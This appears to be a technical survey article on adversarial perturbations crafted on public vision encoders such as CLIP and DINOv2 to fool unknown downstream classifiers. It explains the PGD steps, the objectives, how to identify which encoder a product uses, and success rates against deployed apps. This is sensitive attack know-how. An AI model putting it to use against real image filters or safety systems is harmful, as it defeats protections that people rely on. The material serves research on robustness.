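# Adversarial perturbations crafted on public vision encoders to fool unknown downstream classifiers

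## Public encoders, the classifiers built on them, and what the attacker knows

Many image classifiers have two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, but does not assign the image to a class. The head is one or more layers that turn the embedding into a prediction for one task, such as naming a road sign or a species of flower. Training a good encoder takes a very large number of images and a lot of computing power, while training a head takes little of either, so developers commonly download a public encoder such as CLIP, DINO or SimCLR and adapt it. The resulting classifier is a derivative of that encoder.

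An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. To compute one, an attacker normally needs the classifier's weights or a long series of queries to it. In a downstream-agnostic attack, the attacker has only the public encoder and does not know the downstream classifier's task, labels or head. The attacker alters the image to shift its embedding. Because the head receives only the embedding, a large enough shift can change the prediction for almost any task. Ban and Dong (2022) ran such attacks against encoders pre-trained without labels in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, and the other founding methods had appeared by 2024.

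### How public encoders learn

Most recent encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and carries one vector per patch, called a token, through a stack of identical layers. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical size of 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. The embedding is usually one of the final tokens, or their average. Older encoders are often ResNets, which are convolutional networks that output a single vector.

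Developers train many of these networks by self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves and no person has to label anything. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, sort the main methods into four families:

- Contrastive methods (SimCLR, MoCo) take two altered versions of each image, for example two different crops, and train the encoder to place the two close together and to place different images far apart.
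- Negative-free methods (BYOL, SimSiam) keep the first half of that rule and drop the second. The encoder learns only to give matching embeddings to versions of the same image.
- Clustering methods (SwAV, DeepCluster v2 and, in this scheme, DINO) sort images into groups during training and teach the encoder to put versions of one image in the same group.
- Redundancy-reduction methods (Barlow Twins, VICReg) make each number in the embedding agree across two versions of an image, while discouraging different numbers from carrying the same information.

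Masked-image pre-training, the method behind MAE and BEiT, hides part of an image and trains the network to fill in what is missing. Zheng and colleagues class it as "generative".

According to OpenAI's *Model Card*, the company trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on captioned images, most of them from the web, using a contrastive loss to increase the similarity between each image and its own caption. A user can then classify images without further training, using caption embeddings as the head. The user writes each class as a caption ("a photo of a cat"), embeds the captions, and chooses the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's.

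### Kinds of derivative

If g is the encoder and h is the head, the derivative classifier's prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score in h(g(x)).

In a linear probe, the developer freezes the encoder and trains only the weights W and b of a single linear layer, h(g(x)) = W·g(x) + b. In full fine-tuning, the developer trains all of the encoder's weights together with the head, so the resulting encoder differs from the public one. Parameter-efficient tuning leaves the encoder's original weights fixed and trains small added parts, which still change the embedding. LoRA adds a low-rank update, the product of two thin matrices, to weights in the attention blocks, while AdaptFormer attaches small adapters alongside the fully connected layers. A developer can also freeze the early layers and retrain the later ones.

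Whether a developer retrains only the last layer or fine-tunes the whole network depends on how far the new task is from the old one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, used both methods to build classifiers for several tasks. When they adapted a face-recognition network to recognise 65 faces, retraining only the last layer gave 98.55% accuracy and full fine-tuning gave 75.85%. When they adapted a general-purpose network to recognise flowers, retraining the last layer gave 43.63% and full fine-tuning gave 95.59%.

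Those networks date from 2018, and newer encoders make freezing more attractive. A copy of the Hugging Face model card for DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINO and DINOv2, recommends fine-tuning only as a last resort, because the frozen features should already perform well. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* likewise suggests training a lightweight adapter on a small amount of annotated data. This trend helps attackers because a frozen encoder in a product is an exact copy of the one they can download.

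### How widely developers reuse them

Nobody has counted the deployed models derived from public encoders, so downloads are the nearest substitute. In a community article on Hugging Face (2025), a site that hosts more than two million models, Loïck Bourdois found that the 50 most downloaded publishers had 36.45 billion downloads as of 1 October 2025, about 80% of the site's total. Computer vision accounted for 21.2% of those downloads. The category that includes CLIP and its derivatives accounted for 6.4%, or roughly 2.3 billion. CLIP was the most downloaded vision model.

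Download counts for public encoders are rough, and they don't measure how many deployed products use the encoders. For a single version of CLIP, the model card shows 6.4 million downloads in a month, while a listing on Hugging Face shows 28.8 million. The same listing includes specialised relatives of CLIP, such as fashion-clip, at 2.44 million, and Microsoft's BiomedCLIP for medical images, at 831,000. OpenAI's model card lists any deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, as out of scope.

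Reuse is also concentrated in a few models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. An attack computed on one popular encoder therefore has many potential targets. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced 21% of downloads to models derived by supervised fine-tuning, though that figure covers text and audio as well as images. Fine-tuned vision encoders are fairly easy to find. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) used 26 of them, many from Hugging Face uploads with at least 400 downloads in the preceding month. The study also used 11 standard encoders, including CLIP, DINO, BEiT and MAE, so the encoders targeted in early attack papers are still in use.

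### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and papers usually write the budget as a fraction of that scale. With ε = 8/255, each colour value of each pixel may rise or fall by at most 8 steps. The attacked image is x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change anywhere in the image. Budgets differ between papers. Zheng and colleagues use 10/255, while Ban and Dong use 0.05, which is nearly 13/255.

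A per-image perturbation is a pattern computed separately for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. A patch replaces a small region of the image: x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m, where p holds the patch, m is a mask equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patch is plainly visible, but an attacker could print it and stick it on an object.

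Most of the per-image attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Zheng and colleagues credit to Madry and colleagues (2017).

1. Start from the clean image x plus random noise between −ε and ε.
2. Pass the altered image x′ through the encoder and compute an objective J, for example the distance between g(x′) and g(x).
3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to every pixel, and keep only its sign.
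4. Move every pixel by a small step η in the direction that raises J.
5. Clip any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range. This is the "projection".
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.

Step 1 adds noise because at x′ = x the distance between the two embeddings is zero, its minimum, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. For a universal perturbation, the attacker can run a similar loop on a single δ and average the objective over many images.

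### Counting an attack as a success

Let yᵢ be the true label of image i, x′ᵢ its attacked version, N the number of images, and #{…} the number of images that meet a condition. Two versions of the attack success rate (ASR) are common:

ASR by error = #{i : F(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} / N

ASR by change = #{i : F(x′ᵢ) ≠ F(xᵢ)} / N

Ban and Dong report the first measure, the error rate on the whole test set after the attack, although their optimisation problem maximises the second. The first includes images that the derivative would have misclassified without the attack. Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, report the second and call it the fooling rate. Wang and colleagues attack only images that the derivative classifies correctly, for which the two measures are equal.

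Some attackers want one particular wrong answer. If tᵢ is the label chosen for image i, the targeted fooling rate is

TFR = #{i : F(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ} / N

This is much harder to achieve, since an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label and a targeted one with a single label.

### What the attacker has and lacks

Attacks can be "agnostic" to different degrees. The table compares the assumptions behind three attacks: PAP (pre-trained adversarial perturbations) by Ban and Dong, AdvEncoder by Zhou and colleagues, and DTA (Downstream Transfer Attack) by Zheng and colleagues. PAP and AdvEncoder produce universal perturbations, while DTA produces a separate one for each image.

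| | PAP, Ban and Dong | AdvEncoder, Zhou and colleagues | DTA, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's architecture and weights | has | has | has |
| Encoder's pre-training images | has | lacks | does not need |
| Surrogate data, unrelated to the encoder or the victim | does not need | has | does not need |
| The image to be attacked, in advance | lacks | lacks | has |
| Derivative's training data and labels | lacks | lacks | lacks |
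| Derivative's head and any retrained weights | lacks | lacks | lacks |
| Trial queries to the derivative | none | none | none |

An attacker can easily meet the PAP condition for an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, a standard public collection of labelled photographs, but cannot meet it for CLIP because OpenAI has declined to release CLIP's training images.

AdvEncoder's threat model removes that condition, but some of its experiments do not follow the stricter rule. Zhou and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, as their default surrogate data. CIFAR-10 is also one of their four victim datasets, and some of their encoders were pre-trained on it. In those combinations, the attacker knows more than the threat model allows.

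DTA gives the attacker the test image, which may also reveal much about the task. This assumption is natural in many situations, since someone who uploads a doctored photograph to a content filter has the photograph. A universal perturbation suits an attacker who cannot see the image beforehand, such as one who interferes with a camera feed. Zheng and colleagues argue that per-image perturbations are stronger than universal ones, so comparing DTA with the other attacks partly compares what each attacker has access to.

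All three assume the attacker knows which encoder the derivative uses. Wang and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few queries can reveal this. For each candidate encoder, they crafted an image whose embedding is close to all zeros. If a linear probe uses that encoder, W·g(x) is close to zero and the scores depend almost entirely on the constant b, which leaves them nearly equal across classes. They measured the spread of the scores with the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 (all scores equal) to 1. Across seven derivatives with frozen encoders, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The test did not work on derivatives with retrained layers, where the coefficient always exceeded 0.839.

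An outsider can identify a derivative's source more directly when the derivative runs on a phone. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, extracted the models inside Android apps from Google Play and compared them, layer by layer, with public models on TensorFlow Hub. They found 53 apps that used transfer learning (adapting a trained network to a new task) and successfully attacked 38 of them (71.7%), including apps for recognising skin cancer and traffic signs. They had far more than a public encoder, since they could read each app's weights and label file, and they trained a new model to imitate the victim. The 71.7% therefore does not estimate how often an agnostic attack would work. The study still shows that real products contain lightly modified public models, and that an outsider can match a product to its source.

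### Attacks on transfer learning before 2022

The idea predates the popularity of self-supervised encoders. Wang and colleagues used the fact that each layer in a layered network receives only the output of the layer before it. If the attacker alters one image so that its representation at the last frozen layer is identical to a second image's, every later layer produces the same output for both, whatever its weights. In practice the match is only approximate, because the perturbation budget limits how much the image can change. They needed a picture of the target, but no access to the downstream classifier's weights or training data.

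When Wang and colleagues attacked face recognition with a frozen encoder, 92.6% of their targeted attacks and all of their untargeted ones succeeded. Against their fully fine-tuned flower classifier, the rates fell to 1.1% for targeted attacks and 37.25% for untargeted ones. They attribute the drop to the retraining, which is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks and datasets, which may explain part of it. They also tried a conventional attack on the public network's own classes, and fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled the classifiers derived from that network.

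Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, needed no target image. They started from a blank image and optimised the pixels until one number in the embedding became very large and the others stayed near zero or below. A linear head multiplies that number by a weight for each class, so it picks the class with the largest weight, often with very high confidence. The attacker can make one image for each number in the embedding, up to 4,096 in the face network they used, and try them on a login system until one is accepted. These images are forged inputs rather than perturbed photographs, so no perturbation budget ε applies.

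Two papers from 2020 are closer to the present form of the attack. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes a "label-blind" PGD attack on a frozen ImageNet network with a new last layer for CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255 and 80 steps, the attack raised the derivative's error from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the encoder. Huan and colleagues attacked derivatives they had fine-tuned from ImageNet models, with a budget of 10/255, and changed roughly 22% to 30% of predictions. *Renofeation* (2020) reported that an attack designed for derivatives with a retrained last layer could also fool models fine-tuned end to end. Networks trained from scratch resisted it much better but were often much less accurate.

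Both 2020 attacks used the class scores of the original ImageNet network. The label-blind attack pushed the image towards another ImageNet class, while Huan and colleagues pushed the whole set of scores away from its starting values. SimCLR, DINO and MAE encoders don't output class scores, so an attacker who has only the encoder must define the objective on the embedding or earlier layers.

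## Moving an embedding without labels

Without class scores, the attacker looks for a perturbation that moves the embedding as far from the clean image's embedding as the budget allows. The clean embedding takes the place of a label. The idea predates SimCLR, CLIP and DINO.

### Origins in feature attacks

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) introduced the neural representation distortion method (NRDM) in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*. They used VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, but ignored its class scores. For each image, they ran up to 100 gradient steps to maximise the L2 (straight-line) distance between the clean and altered activations at one intermediate layer of the network.

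The altered images also fooled networks that were not used to compute them. At a budget of 16/255, the accuracy of Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, fell from 95.3% to 5.1%. The detection score of RetinaNet, which locates objects, fell from 53.78 to 5.16, and the accuracy of SegNet, which labels every pixel of a street scene, fell from 79.70% to 32.59%. A budget of 16/255 is large by current standards. At 8/255, RetinaNet still scored 22.75 and SegNet's accuracy was 52.48%. The choice of VGG also mattered, because Naseer and colleagues could not get enough distortion from Inception or ResNet networks.

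They had noticed that when an attack that uses labels ran for more steps on one network, its images became less effective against other networks and distorted the internal features less. A variant with momentum maintained both the effectiveness and the distortion. This is only a correlation, but it suggested maximising the distortion directly.

Two years later, the same group generalised the method as self-supervised perturbation (SSP) in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020), where the distance can be an Lp norm, a Wasserstein distance or a cosine distance. They used the perturbed images for defence, training a network to clean attacked images before a classifier receives them. The attack on a public encoder uses nearly the same algorithm, but the attacker has an advantage that NRDM lacked, because the victim classifier contains the encoder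 used to craft the perturbation.

### Three objectives

The attacker looks for the x′ within the budget that makes an objective J as large as possible. Three choices of J are common.

L2 distance: J(x′) = ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

Cosine distance: J(x′) = 1 − g(x′)·g(x) / (‖g(x′)‖₂ ‖g(x)‖₂)

Contrastive (InfoNCE) loss: J(x′) = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) ]

L2 distance counts changes in the embedding's length as well as its direction. Cosine distance measures only how far the embedding has turned, from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite direction). If an attack doubles the embedding (0.8, 0.6) to (1.6, 1.2), the L2 distance is 1 and the cosine distance is 0. A linear head with no constant term b assigns both embeddings the same class, because every score doubles. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the two objectives are equivalent, since the squared L2 distance is twice the cosine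 distance.

Cosine distance works badly when all of an encoder's embeddings share a large common component. Suppose the average embedding is (10, 0) and an attack moves one image from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is still 0.98, although the image has crossed to the other side of the average. Subtracting the average from both changes the similarity to −1. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the average embedding from a set of images and subtracts it before measuring cosine distance. This strengthened the attack on classifiers built on four encoders, though mostly by a small amount. It lowered accuracy after the attack from 5.6% to 5.4% for DINO, 0.4% to 0.2% for DINOv2, 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE and 10.4% to 9.9% for MSN, a masked-image method.

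In the contrastive loss, s₊ is the cosine similarity between the attacked image and another version of the same image, such as a different crop. Each sₖ is the attacked image's similarity to some other image, and the temperature τ is a small constant that sharpens the differences between these similarities. The attacker maximises this loss, which SimCLR minimises in training. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) devised the attack in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* to train more robust encoders without labels.

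Unlike the two distances, the contrastive loss moves the embedding towards other images. It rises when the attacked image becomes less similar to the other version of itself and more similar to the other images. The pull towards image k is proportional to exp(sₖ/τ), where sₖ is its similarity to the attacked image and τ is the temperature, so the nearest images dominate. The attacker therefore needs a supply of other images, and the nearest one may well belong to the same class, in which case moving towards it does not help fool the classifier.

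### One run of the attack

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński et al., 2024) uses projected gradient descent with L2 distance, a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. The attacker first computes g(x) and keeps it fixed as the reference. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and the random start raises it to 123. If the gradient is positive, meaning that a higher value would increase the distance, the first step raises the pixel to 125. Further increases take it to 127 and then to 128, where it stops because clipping keeps it between 112 and 128. It can still decrease in later steps if the gradient changes sign.

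*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) describes the same loop with cosine distance and calls it a "backbone attack".

The random start is necessary with any encoder because the distance between the embeddings has no usable gradient at the original image. For the squared L2 distance, the gradient is 2Gᵀ(g(x′) − g(x)), where G holds the derivative of every number in the embedding with respect to every pixel, and the difference in brackets is zero at x′ = x. The gradient of cosine distance is also zero there, and the gradient of plain L2 distance is undefined because the function has a sharp point. NRDM already included a random first step to create a starting difference.

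The contrastive loss is an exception because it compares the attacked image with a different version of the photograph, so the gradient is generally not zero at the start. The algorithm that Pulfer and colleagues print uses cosine similarity and starts from the clean image without adding noise. If it were run exactly as printed, only rounding errors could make it start changing the image, so their software may differ.

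### Why small pixel changes move an embedding far

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 values. Choose any direction v in the space of embeddings and let aᵢ be the rate at which the embedding moves along v when pixel value i rises. For small changes δᵢ, the total movement along v is roughly

a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + … + aₙδₙ

An attacker who knows the encoder can give each δᵢ the same sign as aᵢ, so that every term is positive and the movement is ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). With random signs, the terms mostly cancel. If all the aᵢ are similar in size, the aligned change moves the embedding about √n times as far as random noise of the same strength, or 388 times as far for this image. Because encoders are not linear, the approximation holds only near the current image, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after every small step.

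Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 with perturbations limited to a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, a typical pixel change of about 2.5 out of 255. For the smallest DINOv2 model, the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings fell from 1 to −0.8, close to a full reversal. Ordinary edits had little effect by comparison. A classifier on the frozen encoder scored 96.3% on clean images, 95.8% after JPEG compression at quality 50, and 94.5% after a heavy blur. Those edits can change pixels at least as much as the attack does, but they aren't chosen to match the encoder's sensitivities.

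Self-supervised encoders generally share this weakness. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested seven, all ResNet-50s, under a mix of per-image and universal attacks. With the encoders frozen, the classifiers lost between 46% and 57% of their accuracy on ImageNet and between 51% and 60% on other classification tasks. With an encoder trained with labels, the losses were 55% and 60%, respectively. Across encoders, losses on ImageNet and on the other tasks correlated at 0.94, which suggests that much of the weakness lies in the encoder and carries over to each new linear head.

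How far an embedding can move also depends on the images. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) searched for the largest L2 displacement of the embedding within a fixed perturbation budget and averaged it over each dataset. For one ImageNet encoder, the average was 2.75 on photographs of natural and built scenes, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. These figures suggest that an encoder may be far less stable on images unlike its training data, and many developers use encoders on such images. However, this encoder was adversarially trained (trained on attacked images), so the figures do not describe an ordinary public encoder.

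### When a hidden head changes its answer

A large displacement is not yet a wrong answer. Let e = g(x) be the clean embedding, Δ = g(x′) − g(x) the displacement, and y the class that a linear head chooses for the clean image. The head gives class j the score wⱼ·e + bⱼ, so class y leads class j by the margin

mⱼ = (w_y − wⱼ)·e + b_y − bⱼ

After the attack, the lead is mⱼ − (wⱼ − w_y)·Δ. The answer therefore changes only if, for some class j,

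(wⱼ − w_y)·Δ > mⱼ

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). No class can overtake y, then, as long as

‖Δ‖₂ < min over j ≠ y of mⱼ / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂

The right-hand side is the distance from the embedding to the nearest boundary between y and another class. Nern and colleagues prove that a displacement shorter than this distance cannot change the classifier's answer. They also point out that a longer one may or may not change it, depending on its direction.

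Two heads without constant terms classify the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Head A has the weights (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.6 and class 1 leads by 0.2. The two weight vectors differ by a vector of length √2, so the embedding must move at least 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141 to change head A's answer. Head B has the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which differ by a vector of length 2√2. Its scores are 1.4 and −1.4, a lead of 2.8, so the embedding must move at least 2.8/(2√2) ≈ 0.99 to change head B's answer.

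| Displacement | Length | New embedding | Lead of class 1, head A | Lead of class 1, head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.141 | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| (−0.11, 0.11) | 0.156 | (0.69, 0.71) | −0.02 | 2.8 |
| (1, −1) | 1.414 | (1.8, −0.4) | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| (−1.6, −1.2) | 2 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.2 | −2.8 |

Moving by (0.1, −0.1) makes head A more confident in the right answer, while moving by (−0.11, 0.11), which is only slightly longer, flips its answer. Neither move changes head B's scores, because the two numbers still sum to 1.4. The move (1, −1) is ten times as long as the first and fools neither head. An attack that maximises L2 distance could make this move and leave the image deep inside its own class.

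To fool heads they cannot see, attackers must move the embedding far enough along wⱼ − w_y for at least one class j in most of the heads that a developer might train. Simply lengthening a random displacement is inefficient. In 768 dimensions, its component along any fixed direction is typically 1/√768 of its length, or about 1/28. A task with many classes helps the attacker because there are more boundaries to cross.

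The last row of the table offers a partial solution. Reversing an embedding turns every score wⱼ·e into −wⱼ·e, so the class with the highest score becomes the one with the lowest. A complete reversal therefore fools every linear head without constant terms, whatever its task, unless the classes' scores are all equal. Cosine distance is largest at exactly this reversal, which gives it an advantage over L2 distance. With centring, the reversal is around the average embedding, and it works on heads that give all classes about the same score for the average image. Real heads can favour some classes, and real attacks stop short of a full reversal, so some images keep their label.

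Experiments on linear probes are consistent with this. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared their L2 attack with a conventional attack that used the head and the labels, at the same budget and number of steps. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack cut the accuracy of a classifier on the small DINOv2 model from 94% to 1%. On STL10, another ten-class set of photographs, it cut the accuracy of a classifier on the larger "base" model from 99% to 20%, while the conventional attack cut it to 0%. Perturbations within the budget could therefore fool the head on the 20% of images still classified correctly, but maximising distance did not find them. The embeddings of those images may have moved far but stayed within their class, or the search may have failed to move them. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the L2 attack reduced accuracy to 0% on all three standard encoders they tested.

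The head also affects how much accuracy is lost. Çağatan and colleagues used a one-step attack and measured how far the head's scores turned relative to the embedding. With frozen encoders, this ratio explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the SwAV classifier's scores turned 3.1 times as far as its embeddings, and it lost 79% of its accuracy. For SimCLR, the ratio was 1.5 and the loss was 58%. The comparison covers only eight encoders and one weak attack, but it is consistent with the margin condition, in which the damage depends on both the head's weights and the displacement.

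### Attacks on DINOv2 and similar encoders

The first attacks on this family of encoders targeted particular outputs. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, were the first to study attacks on DINO encoders. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, altered images' CLIP and DINOv2 features so that a detector would reject images that belonged to the task or accept images that didn't. By 2025, researchers had the broader aim of altering a single image so that it disrupts every task built on the encoder.

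Pulfer and colleagues tested this on 18 public encoders from seven pre-training methods, including DINO, DINOv2 and MAE. They minimised the centred cosine similarity in 50 steps with a budget of 8/255. They saved each attacked image as a PNG and reloaded it, so the results include the effect of rounding in a real image file. They could attack either the class token, which summarises the whole image, or the patch tokens, which describe its parts.

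The table gives their results for two sizes of DINOv2 with frozen weights, tested on PascalVOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The classification score is the percentage of correct answers. Segmentation, which labels every pixel, is scored from 0 to 100 on the overlap between predicted and true regions. Unlike the label-free attacks, the last two attacks used the head of the task named.

| Attack | Classification, small | Segmentation, small | Classification, base | Segmentation, base |
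|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Label-free, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Label-free, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Using the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Using the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The label-free attack on the patch tokens did almost as much damage as an attack that used the head. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that label-free attacks carry over to other tasks better than attacks aimed at one task. Their results clearly support this for attacks aimed at segmentation, which left over 40% of classifications correct, but not for attacks aimed at classification. On the base model, an attack aimed at classification harmed segmentation more than the label-free attack on the class token did.

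The attack that moves an embedding farthest is not always the most harmful. In a separate comparison on the small model, the class-token attack moved the class token to a similarity of −0.8 and left 7.5% of classifications correct. The patch-token attack moved it only to −0.3 but left 0.1% correct, probably because the classification head also used the patch tokens.

The attack also worked on image retrieval, where a system searches a collection for pictures of the same building. On the easiest set of queries, the small DINOv2 model's precision score fell from 82.1 to 0.6. The score of the giant model, which has over a billion weights, fell from 85.2 to 7.4, so size helped only a little.

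These figures depend on the attacker using the same encoder as the classifier. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on iBOT, a relative of DINO, and allowed a more visible distortion of 32 decibels. Accuracy on iBOT fell to 0.1%, but a classifier on DINOv2 still got 85.5% right. A stronger optimisation method, which transforms the image during the attack, reduced the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 39.2%. They acknowledge that resizing or flipping an attacked image can undo the effect.

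Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, compared attacks with and without labels on classifiers built from vision transformers. At a budget of only 2/255, an attack using L2 distance alone fooled the classifiers on 96.5% to 98.1% of images, depending on the network. Projected gradient descent with labels fooled them on 99.8% to 100%.

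Silva and colleagues also tried a second objective based on attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token in a transformer layer draws on the others. This objective reduces the overlap between the clean and altered attention weights in the last layer. (Their formula for combining the two objectives minimises both terms, which would pull the embeddings together, so the sign of the distance term is probably a misprint.) On its own, the attention objective fooled 83.5% to 86.4% of images, clearly fewer than L2 distance did. It was more effective against segmentation with the small DINOv2 model. The embedding objective reduced the segmentation overlap score from 0.420 on clean images to 0.026, while the attention objective reduced it to 0.008, slightly below the 0.010 achieved by an attack that used the segmentation head. They attribute the difference to the tasks, since a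 classifier depends on the overall representation of an image and segmentation depends on the relations between its parts.

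## Choosing which layer of the encoder to disturb

Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so a perturbation that moves the public embedding far may move the fine-tuned model's embedding much less. Pulfer and colleagues found that their attacks transferred poorly to fully fine-tuned models, although tuning with LoRA gave no protection. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) explains the poor transfer theoretically for the Segment Anything Model (SAM), Meta's public network for outlining objects. The update direction that maximises embedding distance on public SAM deviates from the direction that would work on a fine-tuned version. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) adds that researchers had barely verified whether embedding-distance attacks on SAM transfer to downstream models.

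An attacker can instead target an earlier layer k, whose output gₖ(x) depends only on the weights of layers 1 to k. If fine-tuning barely alters those weights, the perturbation disturbs layer k of the fine-tuned model almost exactly as it does in the public encoder. The later layers may still weaken the disturbance before it reaches the head, since the attack is computed without them. An attack on the last layer is computed through the whole encoder, but it relies on weights that the developer may have changed.

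### How much fine-tuning changes each layer

Ban and Dong based PAP on a measurement of how much fine-tuning changes each layer's weights. They fine-tuned two ResNets pre-trained with SimCLRv2 (a later version of SimCLR) and a vision transformer pre-trained with MAE, then computed the Frobenius norm of the change in each layer, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its weights. In all three encoders, the later layers changed more. Their explanation is that early layers detect edges and textures, which almost all kinds of images share, so these layers need little change for a new task.

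The norm also grows with the number of weights in a layer. The later layers of a ResNet have many more weights than the early ones, so layer size may explain part of the rise in the ResNets. The MAE result is better evidence because the blocks of a vision transformer are all the same size.

Dividing the change by the norm of the original weights removes most of the effect of size. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) did this for a self-supervised transformer trained on orbital trajectories. The relative change was below 0.02 in blocks 0 to 4 and above 0.10 in blocks 5 to 10. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the language model OLMo2-13B, with very small changes in the early layers and a steady increase after the midpoint. This is possibly because the training signal weakens as it passes back from the output through the layers.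 Neither network classifies images, but the pattern does not seem limited to Ban and Dong's three encoders.

It is not universal either. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) measured the gradient each layer receives at the start of fine-tuning. In vision transformers, including CLIP and DINO, and in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the first layer had a much larger gradient than the other pre-trained layers. In a vision transformer, this layer turns image patches into tokens. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves weights in proportion to their gradients, so it initially changes this layer the most. AdamW, the other common optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels the effect.

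The optimiser used in pre-training seems to affect how large the first layer's gradients are. When Kumar and colleagues pre-trained the same ResNet design in two ways, the first layer had larger gradients than the others after AdamW and smaller ones after SGD. An attacker who relies on the first layer staying unchanged therefore also relies on the developer's choice of optimiser. But developers have a reason to freeze that layer, because with SGD, doing so raised average accuracy from 72.0% to 76.7% on test images of a different kind from the training images. A developer who freezes it keeps an exact copy of the public encoder's first layer.

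Parameter-efficient tuning can distribute the changes differently across layers. *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that selects which LoRA blocks to switch on. In CLIP, it mostly selected blocks in the final layers, but in a small DINO encoder it selected blocks across the network.

### PAP's attack on the first layer

Ban and Dong call their method the Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack (L4A). It computes one universal perturbation δ by minimising

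L_base(δ) = −E ‖g₁(x + δ)‖²

where E is the average over ImageNet images x and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared activations. Because of the minus sign, minimising the loss makes the first layer's activations as large as the budget allows. "Layer" has a broad meaning here, since Ban and Dong divide each encoder into five blocks and treat each block as a layer.

Unlike the embedding distances, this loss generally has a usable gradient at δ = 0, so the attack can start without random noise. It also suits a universal perturbation because a convolution is linear. Since W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, δ adds the same response Wδ to every image before any non-linear step. For example, a filter in the first layer might subtract each pixel from its neighbour to detect vertical edges. Stripes that alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 change that difference by 0.1 everywhere, so the filter detects edges all over a photo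 of a plain wall.

Ban and Dong illustrate the effect with an image from a car-recognition task. On the clean image, the fine-tuned network responded to informative parts such as tyres and lamps. The perturbation raised activations across the whole image and masked those parts in both the public and the fine-tuned networks.

A second version of the attack enlarges the activations of two layers:

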